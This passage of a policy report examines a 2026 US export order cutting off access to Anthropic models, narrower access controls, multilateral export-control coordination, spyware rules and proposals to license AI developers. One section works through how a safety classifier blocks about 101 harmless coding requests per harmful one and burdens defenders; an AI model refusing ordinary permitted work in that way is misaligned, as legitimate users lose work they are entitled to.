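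It is unclear whether other laws would have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government has a precedent for restricting a service itself. But Harvard Law Review points out that the sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. The Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption in the export regulations for widely distributed software. That defence seems doubtful, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not obtain a copy of it.

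The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the question by letting BIS license remote access itself. When the House passed the bill, BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Remote access, as defined in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, whether the access is deliberate, reckless or negligent. The bill's existence weakens the department's case, because Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had. The Senate version's sponsors likewise note in the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

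BIS's later conduct also suggests some doubt about the June theory. When it restricted rented computing in November 2026, it attached the licence requirement to the chips in the data centre, as Morrison Foerster describes, and left the rental itself outside export law.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every power the department could claim. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on.

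### No published criteria

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS's confidential letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers have often led to public rules. Secrecy does limited harm there because the seller knows which buyer to avoid. The June letter, however, took a product away from the general public, and customers learned what it required only because Anthropic published a statement and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

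Other developers could not tell what would trigger a similar order. The members of Congress asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and what evidence would persuade it to lift the requirement. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the selective use of export controls against a company the administration already disliked. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, because anyone could ask why a similar model had not been restricted, but they would not rule it out.

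Kessler was sceptical that more regulation means more security, though he expected further rules on model releases. He pointed out that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignores the voluntary review President Trump set up by executive order in June. An unpredictable penalty may well persuade companies to cooperate, but it may also discourage them from inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses if BIS can take a product off the market within hours of an unfavourable report.

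### What the order achieved

The main advantage of controlling access is speed. BIS needed a year to close the A800 loophole in its chip rules, but a letter that arrived one Friday afternoon in June led to two models going offline worldwide that night. Access controls are also reversible, so if officials overreact, they can restore the service and customers lose only some weeks of use.

The order's security benefit depends on whether Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If it did, the order denied it to them while Anthropic improved the safeguards. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic found, attackers lost almost nothing, because the order did not apply to those models. The government could have sent similar letters to other American developers, but it has no comparable power over a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

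The order hurt defenders more than attackers, at least in the case of Mythos 5. Anthropic had released that model only to vetted partners who used it to protect software, so nearly all the use the order stopped was legitimate. The American partners on the approved list lost access for two weeks, and any flaws they would have found in that time stayed open. An attacker could have used another model.

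The order also achieved its stated aim of keeping foreigners out only by keeping Americans out too, which is unusual for an export control. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the change was meant to comply with the order. A second order might therefore be easier to limit to foreigners, though with more intrusive checks on everyone.

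### Allies and foreign customers

Axios reports that the shutdown caused uncertainty among American allies and left them less able to defend themselves against cyberattacks. The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet under the order it would have needed a licence to use the model, as a Chinese laboratory would. Lutnick sent the letter shortly before he travelled with President Trump to a G7 summit in France.

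Allies also waited longer for the most capable model. The 26 June exemption restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners in Project Glasswing. An American agency would naturally put American organisations first, but this is hard to defend on security grounds, because attackers who break into a European software supplier can also reach its American customers.

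Businesses abroad learned that they can lose access to an American model without notice. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and plan for the sudden loss of a model they depend on. Spencer Fane points out that typical contracts give customers a credit for an outage of a few hours and may let them cancel after a very long one, but leave a gap for an outage of 18 days. A company that takes HSF Kramer's advice will keep a second model ready. If it wants one that the US government cannot cut off, the obvious choice is an open-weight model on its own servers, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Repeated orders of this kind could therefore move foreign users to models with fewer safeguards and no supplier to monitor misuse.

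### Narrower ways to limit access

The 26 June exemption used an **approved-user list**. It avoided the problem of nationality by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. Officials can vet a hundred organisations in two weeks, but not hundreds of millions of people. On the same day, OpenAI used a similar arrangement to release GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved.

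Lists of approved users suit a specialised tool such as Mythos 5 better than a general product. They tend to favour large, well-known organisations over small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. They also give officials influence over which companies get the best technology first, so the selection criteria matter. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called its own list a "short-term step".

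**Identity checks** could in principle exclude only the people a government wants to keep out of a model. The June order would have required checking both citizenship and immigration status, since permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign persons, and a check classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would wrongly admit 600,000 foreign persons and lock out 400,000 eligible users. Business users are even harder to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees and the provider sees only the company.

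Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. Almost none of those 60 million people are dangerous, and a criminal with an American passport would pass a nationality check. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to work for security firms, and other attackers have used stolen access keys. Identity checks make more sense for a few high-risk functions, where the provider can ask who the customers are, who they work for and which systems they have permission to test.

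A **capability limit** blocks certain kinds of request for all users and leaves the rest of the model available. Fable 5 already worked this way, and the improved classifier extended the approach. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The provider does not need to know users' nationalities, and the limit also protects against domestic misuse.

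The burden of blocking falls mainly on honest users, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, about 101 mistakes for every success. These rates are illustrative, and Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent refers only to the technique that Amazon reported. Such mistakes affect security staff most, because a request to find the flaws in a program reads the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flags more harmless coding work than the old one did. Vetted access for defenders would reduce this burden, so capability limits and approved-user lists work well together.

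**Graduated orders** would let a government choose among these measures according to how serious the problem is. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review AI security, with legal power to impose proportionate emergency measures on any developer. He expects critics to object that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. His answer is that the present system is already open to capture, because one company's unverified claim about another can decide what the government does. A law along these lines might set out four steps:

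1. The agency gives the developer its evidence and a short deadline, perhaps 48 hours, to fix the fault or dispute it.
2. If the fault remains, the developer must switch off the affected function or send those requests to a weaker model.
3. If the fault exposes many dangerous functions, only vetted users keep access.
4. If nothing less would work, the agency suspends the model for a fixed period, and has to give written reasons to extend it.

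By Anthropic's account of the events in June, the case would have ended by the second step. By Sacks's account, the company had already refused to act, so officials could have moved on to the third or fourth. Either way, the government would have had a written record of what it knew and what it had asked for. The agency would also need the power to skip steps, because 48 hours is a long time to wait during an attack.

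Officials would need an agreed measure of how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is to decide where to start. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would address the main dispute of June, since a weakness that adds nothing to widely available tools would score low. But these companies would be judging their own and their rivals' products, so a government would need to do its own scoring.

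Export law is an awkward basis for such a system because it applies to transfers to foreigners, while the second step would also affect Americans. The department obtained that result in June only through negotiation. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, which Congress would have to pass.

### China's draft leaves online access alone

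China's October 2026 draft on AI technology exports, by contrast, would not control online use of large models, however powerful they are. This is close to the American position before June 2026, and it gives foreign customers a written rule they can use for planning.

The draft offers little protection against misuse through online services, because a hostile user can get dangerous help from a hosted model without having a copy of it. Foreign victims would depend on the developer's own safeguards and on other Chinese laws. Beijing could probably still use the temporary controls in its Export Control Law in an emergency, so a Chinese ministry might cut off foreign users as abruptly as the Commerce Department did.

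## How states coordinate their export controls

The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours because the American company was the only supplier of the two models. Most controlled items have suppliers in several countries, so a buyer refused in one can try another. Since the start of the Cold War, exporting states have tried to prevent this by agreeing on what to control, and for several decades they could also block one another's sales.

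### When one country's refusal is enough

Suppose a chip factory wants ten etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon, and plans to buy six from American companies and four from a Japanese one. The US government then bans the American sales. If the Japanese company can make all ten, the factory loses nothing. If it can make only seven, the factory starts with those and gets the other three once the Japanese company expands, partly with money that would have gone to its American rivals.

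A chip factory needs many kinds of machine, however, and cannot finish a chip without all of them. Governments can therefore stop production by cutting off one kind, provided they control every company that can make it. The main suppliers outside China come from three countries.

| Machine | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (prints the circuit pattern) | none | Canon, Nikon | ASML |
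| Etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron | none |
| Deposition (adds thin layers) | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron | ASM International |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | ASML |

Advanced lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools to replace, and no American company makes them. The United States therefore needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or must claim authority over those countries' products through the foreign direct product rule.

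### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its West European allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members kept common lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, which any one of them could block.

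The veto could not stop a company that lied to its own government. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the electronic controls. The case became public in 1987, and the U.S. Congress responded by banning imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years.

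CoCom closed in 1994, when its members no longer treated Russia as an enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members set lists of weapons and dual-use items by consensus, and each then decides for itself which exports to license.

Suppose Germany refuses on 1 March to license a sensitive machine for a buyer outside the group, and the buyer turns to an Italian company. Under CoCom's rules for communist countries, Italy would have needed Germany's consent. Under Wassenaar, Germany has until 30 April to tell the other members about its refusal. Italy may approve the sale anyway, and after doing so has up to 60 days to report that it has undercut Germany, by which time the machine may already have arrived.

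*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the Wassenaar Arrangement, along with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, as a model for restricting the computing power behind dangerous AI. Wassenaar is the weakest of the three because it has no inspectors and cannot stop a member from licensing exports freely. Its main product is its control list, which gives dozens of customs services the same description of each item.

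### Consensus with Russia as a member

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires every member's agreement, so Russia, which is a member, can block controls that others want partly because of concerns about Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to add new technologies to the list. Russia also receives the information members exchange through the arrangement, which gives the others a reason to share less.

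Groups of states have bypassed the Russian veto by writing the same technical text into their national lists. Quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to calculate, are the clearest case. During 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain and Canada each began to control machines with at least 34 working qubits, the basic units of such a computer, and the United States followed in September 2024. Whether a machine is controlled also depends on its error rate. For example, a machine with 100 to 199 qubits needs a licence only if its basic two-qubit operation fails at most once in 1,000 attempts.

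The American rule of September 2024 also covered certain chipmaking tools and the know-how for the newest type of transistor. Exporters generally need no individual licence to send these items to a country that BIS recognises as having matching controls, which gives other countries an incentive to adopt such controls. In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its common list, including items that some Wassenaar members had blocked the group from adopting.

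States can adopt matching control lists quickly, but doing so leaves out most other means of coordination. No secretariat records which export licences each state has refused, states bring their lists into force at different times, and any state can change its list on its own. Such differences can matter a lot for chipmaking equipment.

### The United States, Japan and the Netherlands

The most advanced lithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes them, and it has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government let the company's export licence lapse in 2019. Later disputes are mostly about the previous generation, called immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer in several passes, but this costs more and causes more defects.

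| In force | Country | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for tools used to make advanced chips in China; Americans may not help the factories that make them |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for newer immersion machines and some deposition tools |
| November 2023 | United States | Claims authority over some older Dutch immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories |
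| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls 24 more types of tool; exempts Japan and the Netherlands from a new foreign direct product rule |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules. Japan required licences for all destinations, with an easier procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions.

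The dispute over older lithography machines concerned overlay error, which is how far one printed layer of a chip may be out of line with the layer below. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, whereas the American rule of that November went up to 2.4. A machine with an error of 1.6 nanometres could therefore leave the Netherlands without a Dutch licence but still need an American one if it contained any American part and was going to a factory for advanced chips. The American rule did not apply where the exporting country had its own control on the machine. The Dutch government adopted such a control in 2024, which tightened the restrictions and moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague.

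### What the differences allowed

Eleven months passed between the first American rule and the first Dutch one. China accounted for 8 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, which ended four weeks after the Dutch rule took effect. Some of this rise was probably stockpiling, though ASML attributed it mainly to orders placed in 2022 or earlier for less advanced factories, which it could fill once other customers delayed theirs. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip that the manufacturer SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process, well beyond what the American rule was meant to allow.

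The House of Representatives' select committee on China found that the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, sold Chinese customers $38 billion worth of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Most of these sales were lawful. Gaps between countries' controls explain only part of the total, since American companies also contributed to it and all three governments still allowed most sales to factories making older kinds of chip.

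The main remaining difference is servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not maintain machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even machines they can no longer sell there. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for closing this gap, says China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that need constant attention from ASML. Toolmakers keep staff at the factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns.

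Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts it, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion lithography machine needs a special laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell many other parts. Chinese etching and deposition tools are close to good enough for advanced chips, but Chinese lithography machines are not, so a servicing ban would probably have the most effect on ASML's machines.

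### The MATCH Act

Members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to make allies adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets a timetable. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the main dates would be:

1. By 2 March, after 60 days, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers. Talks with allies start at once.
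2. By 31 May, after 150 days, they either certify that all supplier countries have matching controls or tell Congress which ones do not.
3. For any country on that list, they extend American jurisdiction to its equipment, and refuse licences to supply or service the covered factories.
4. If an ally is making verifiable progress, they may postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, to 29 August.

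If the ally later adopts matching controls, officials may lift the American ones. They must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has substantially weakened its own. The act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates its effect by calling it nearly permanent.

The bill would extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines with any controlled American content, instead of the usual 25 per cent. It would also cover machines containing a chip that officials presume was made with American technology, which describes almost every chip. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, says it covers all facilities of five Chinese companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. That would include factories making older chips. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026),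 has two sponsors from each party.

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American companies have lost sales and service income for years while Washington waited for its allies. The Dutch government replies that it decides what Dutch companies may export. In *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, Stan (2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma thinks the bill goes "way too far" and told parliament he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed. ASML has up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

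Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state agency Xinhua relayed a report by Politico. Germany has its own stake because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are key suppliers to ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls are effective and that there is no leakage. But the American complaint is mainly about sales and servicing that European law permits. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

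ChinaTalk compares the dispute with one in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because talks have gone on for years and the bill threatens particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. It wrote this before the ministers' meeting, and opposition since then has been broader than one would expect from its argument.

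The bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and negotiators have discussed attaching it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad and thinks it may be left out of the defence bill and delayed until next year. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Gallego still expects enough support for some further restrictions. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington lobbying against the bill.

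Even if it does not pass, the bill may push allies to tighten their own controls, because doing so lets them keep the licensing decisions. The Dutch did this in 2024 with the older immersion lithography machines. But an ally that aligns under threat has little reason to enforce the rules vigorously, and the United States cannot inspect a Dutch service contract without Dutch help.

### Pax Silica

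Pax Silica is a looser group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that in June 2026 Washington announced plans to expand it. In November, ten states signed its San Francisco Declaration. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they promised to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task.

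The Pax Silica declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its members therefore don't have to match one another's controls. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the group will finance and monitor its projects, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million scheme to verify cargo in Panama that could help find smuggled servers. For now, Pax Silica is mostly a way for governments to invest together and talk, and a common export policy would need a separate agreement.

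### Spyware as a test of controls on software

Export controls on machines are easier to enforce because machines are large and need servicing. Commercial spyware is a closer comparison for AI models. Companies sell governments software that secretly takes over a phone and copies its messages. This software can cross a border as a file, and the same techniques help researchers find and fix security flaws.

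In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences or monitoring to extract data or make the device run someone else's instructions. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The members left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled, partly so that people with infected phones would not become exporters when they travelled.

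Security researchers objected most strongly to the part on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the manufacturer how an attack would work, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed its version in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Under the deemed export rule, two colleagues of different nationalities in a Texas office might also have needed a licence to discuss a flaw. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because taking the results out of Japan would have been legally difficult.

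BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the part on systems for operating intrusion software to "command and control". The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The EU had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014, so for over seven years European vendors needed a licence under an entry that did not apply to their American competitors.

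The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation went further by covering some surveillance products that are on no list. An exporter needs a licence for an item specially designed for covert surveillance if the authorities say the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines mention facial recognition as a technology that could qualify. A member state must also consult another EU country before licensing a sale which that country has refused, and must explain its decision to the other member states if it goes ahead. This is stronger than Wassenaar's duty to report afterwards, but the country that refused cannot block the sale.

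Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together on the trade in hacking tools. Israel, home to several of the best-known vendors, did not sign the opening declaration. In April 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice on how governments should buy, use and regulate such tools.

### Did spyware vendors stop or move?

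Export controls have seriously damaged several spyware vendors. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails exposed its customers, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside Europe. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence and seized its accounts. The company became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the following year. When BIS put Israel's NSO Group on the Entity List in November 2021, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its companies' cyber exports from 102 to 37. Apple and WhatsApp also sued NSO, so export controls were only one of its problems.

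Other vendors moved to new countries or operated across several. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until police there began investigating it in 2019. He then built up the spyware group Intellexa, with a base in Greece. Greece applies the same EU regulation as Germany, but its government admitted in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar. The US Treasury sanctioned Dilian and companies in the group in March 2024. Predator's activity fell for a while, but the security company Recorded Future later found new infrastructure and, in 2025, signs of a customer in Mozambique.

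The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped 435 spyware vendors, investors and related organisations in 42 countries in 2024 and described moving between jurisdictions as a common strategy. Its data show where companies registered but not always why, and taxes or access to engineers may explain some of the moves. Nobody knows how much spyware governments would have bought without the controls. The evidence is consistent with a trade in which a determined regulator can ruin a company, but its staff, investors and customers move to another.

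### What carries over to AI

States took years to define spyware because the first text described a method that both attackers and defenders use. AI models are easier to define in one respect, because training compute is a number. The withdrawn American control on weights and China's 2026 draft both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, although the two governments did not coordinate. They would still have to agree on how to count operations. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 2 × 10²⁵ in later training would exceed the threshold if officials counted both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if they counted only the main run. If countries counted differently, a developer could choose where to incorporate on that basis.

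Exchanging records of refused licences would be most useful for chips and rented computing, where a buyer can approach suppliers in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore in the same week. It would work only if each country recorded the company's name and ultimate owner in the same form. It would not catch a developer that stays under the licence threshold by renting from several operators, because none of them would have to refuse it. To catch that developer, governments would also have to exchange records of large customers, and operators would want assurances that competitors could not see those records.

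States should include research exemptions in the first version of a control. A clause for people who test a model or report a weakness, like the one Wassenaar adopted in 2017, could have exempted Britain's AI Security Institute from the June order against Anthropic. The clause would have to define the exempt activity precisely, because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also claimed to be testing defences.

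Shared rules have little effect unless states enforce them comparably, as the Greek licences for Predator show. A small exporting state that would suffer little of the harm needs another reason to be strict, such as access to American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models. A government could ask for such a guarantee in return for matching American controls, and after June 2026 it would probably want the guarantee in writing.

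## Licensing AI developers and aligning national rules

A government that considers a model too dangerous for anyone, at home or abroad, has to regulate its developer, through a licence or a weaker tool such as registration or an audit. Countries' rules for developers differ as much as their export controls do, so a developer may have to satisfy several governments with one model. Someone who wants to misuse AI can still choose a different model that none of those governments has examined.

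### What a licence would require

A government could require a licence to train a model or to release one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how both requirements could grow out of milder ones. Companies would at first only have to notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. Similarly, a duty to share safety tests could become a "release gate", where a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy its model.

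Either licence needs rules on six points:

1. **Trigger.** The law has to define which models need a licence. A release licence can use tested abilities, but a training licence has to rely mainly on planned computing power, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
2. **Evidence.** The developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that the model or training run is acceptably safe, with test results and details of how it protects the weights.
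3. **Examiner.** Government staff or approved private auditors check the evidence and run their own tests.
4. **Conditions.** The developer might have to report incidents, keep certain safeguards switched on or limit a dangerous function to vetted users.
5. **Renewal.** The licence could expire after a fixed period or when the model changes substantially, so the law must say how much extra training counts as a new model.
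6. **Withdrawal.** The authority needs stated grounds for suspending a licence, and the developer needs a way to appeal. Suspension comes too late for published weights, so an open-weight model needs a stricter examination before release.

Most existing rules are weaker than this:

| Tool | What the developer does | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tells an authority who it is and what it offers | No |
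| Mandatory disclosure | Publishes its safety policy and test results | No |
| Audit | Lets an outsider check its conduct | Not by itself |
| Review before release | Gives officials early access to the model | Only if the law adds that power |
| Licence | Waits for permission | Yes |

A developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing a poor safety policy, and it can pass an audit that only checks whether it follows that policy. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies therefore asked for binding standards set by the government as well as mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

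### Proposals in Congress

Licensing had industry support at first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation. A Senate proposal published that year by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body and to have programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

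The idea returned in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which makes it a full release licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.
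- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, described by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the government licenses the verifiers.

The Ban Superintelligence Act is harsher. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that it would require developers to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could move the threshold as the technology advances. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. A government could also have the power to withdraw models without licensing them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

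### The voluntary federal review

For now, the federal government relies on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers of covered models may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

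*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review became a licence in practice. Its main evidence is that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and that the administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later. The think tank, a critic of President Trump, cites no direct threat to OpenAI but infers one from Anthropic's experience. The inference is reasonable, because OpenAI complied even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

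The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to deadlines, grounds for delay or the procedure for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress warns that as long as those stay secret, a president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons. It wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and court review, and possibly a congressional override.

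On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI added voluntary promises about their own conduct. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord covers internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by an independent board committee, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Deadlines followed in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

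The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep every promise on time and still release a dangerous model in February, before any auditor had reported.

### Objections to licensing

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a plan under which CAISI would test each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a test constrains developers only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with frequent releases.

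Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and each test occupies one team for four weeks. Four teams could do those 160 team-weeks of work if each worked 40 weeks a year. But if ten models arrive in the same week, the last two will not be ready for twelve weeks. A strict licence would make honest customers wait, including those who want the model for defence, while a deadline like the one in the plan would let some models out untested. New legislation is also slow. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

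Licensing may also favour large companies over small ones. If an application cost $5 million, for example, it would add 8 per cent to the cost of a $63 million training run but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion run. A high threshold exempts most small companies, but the largest developers could still influence the tests because they have much of the expertise.

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models of its time, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. Ansari also notes that developers can keep a capable model under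 a threshold by using distillation or splitting up the training. Testing a model's abilities is a more direct measure, but it happens after training and may miss what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. It therefore makes sense to test models trained above a compute threshold and decide which to restrict based on the results.

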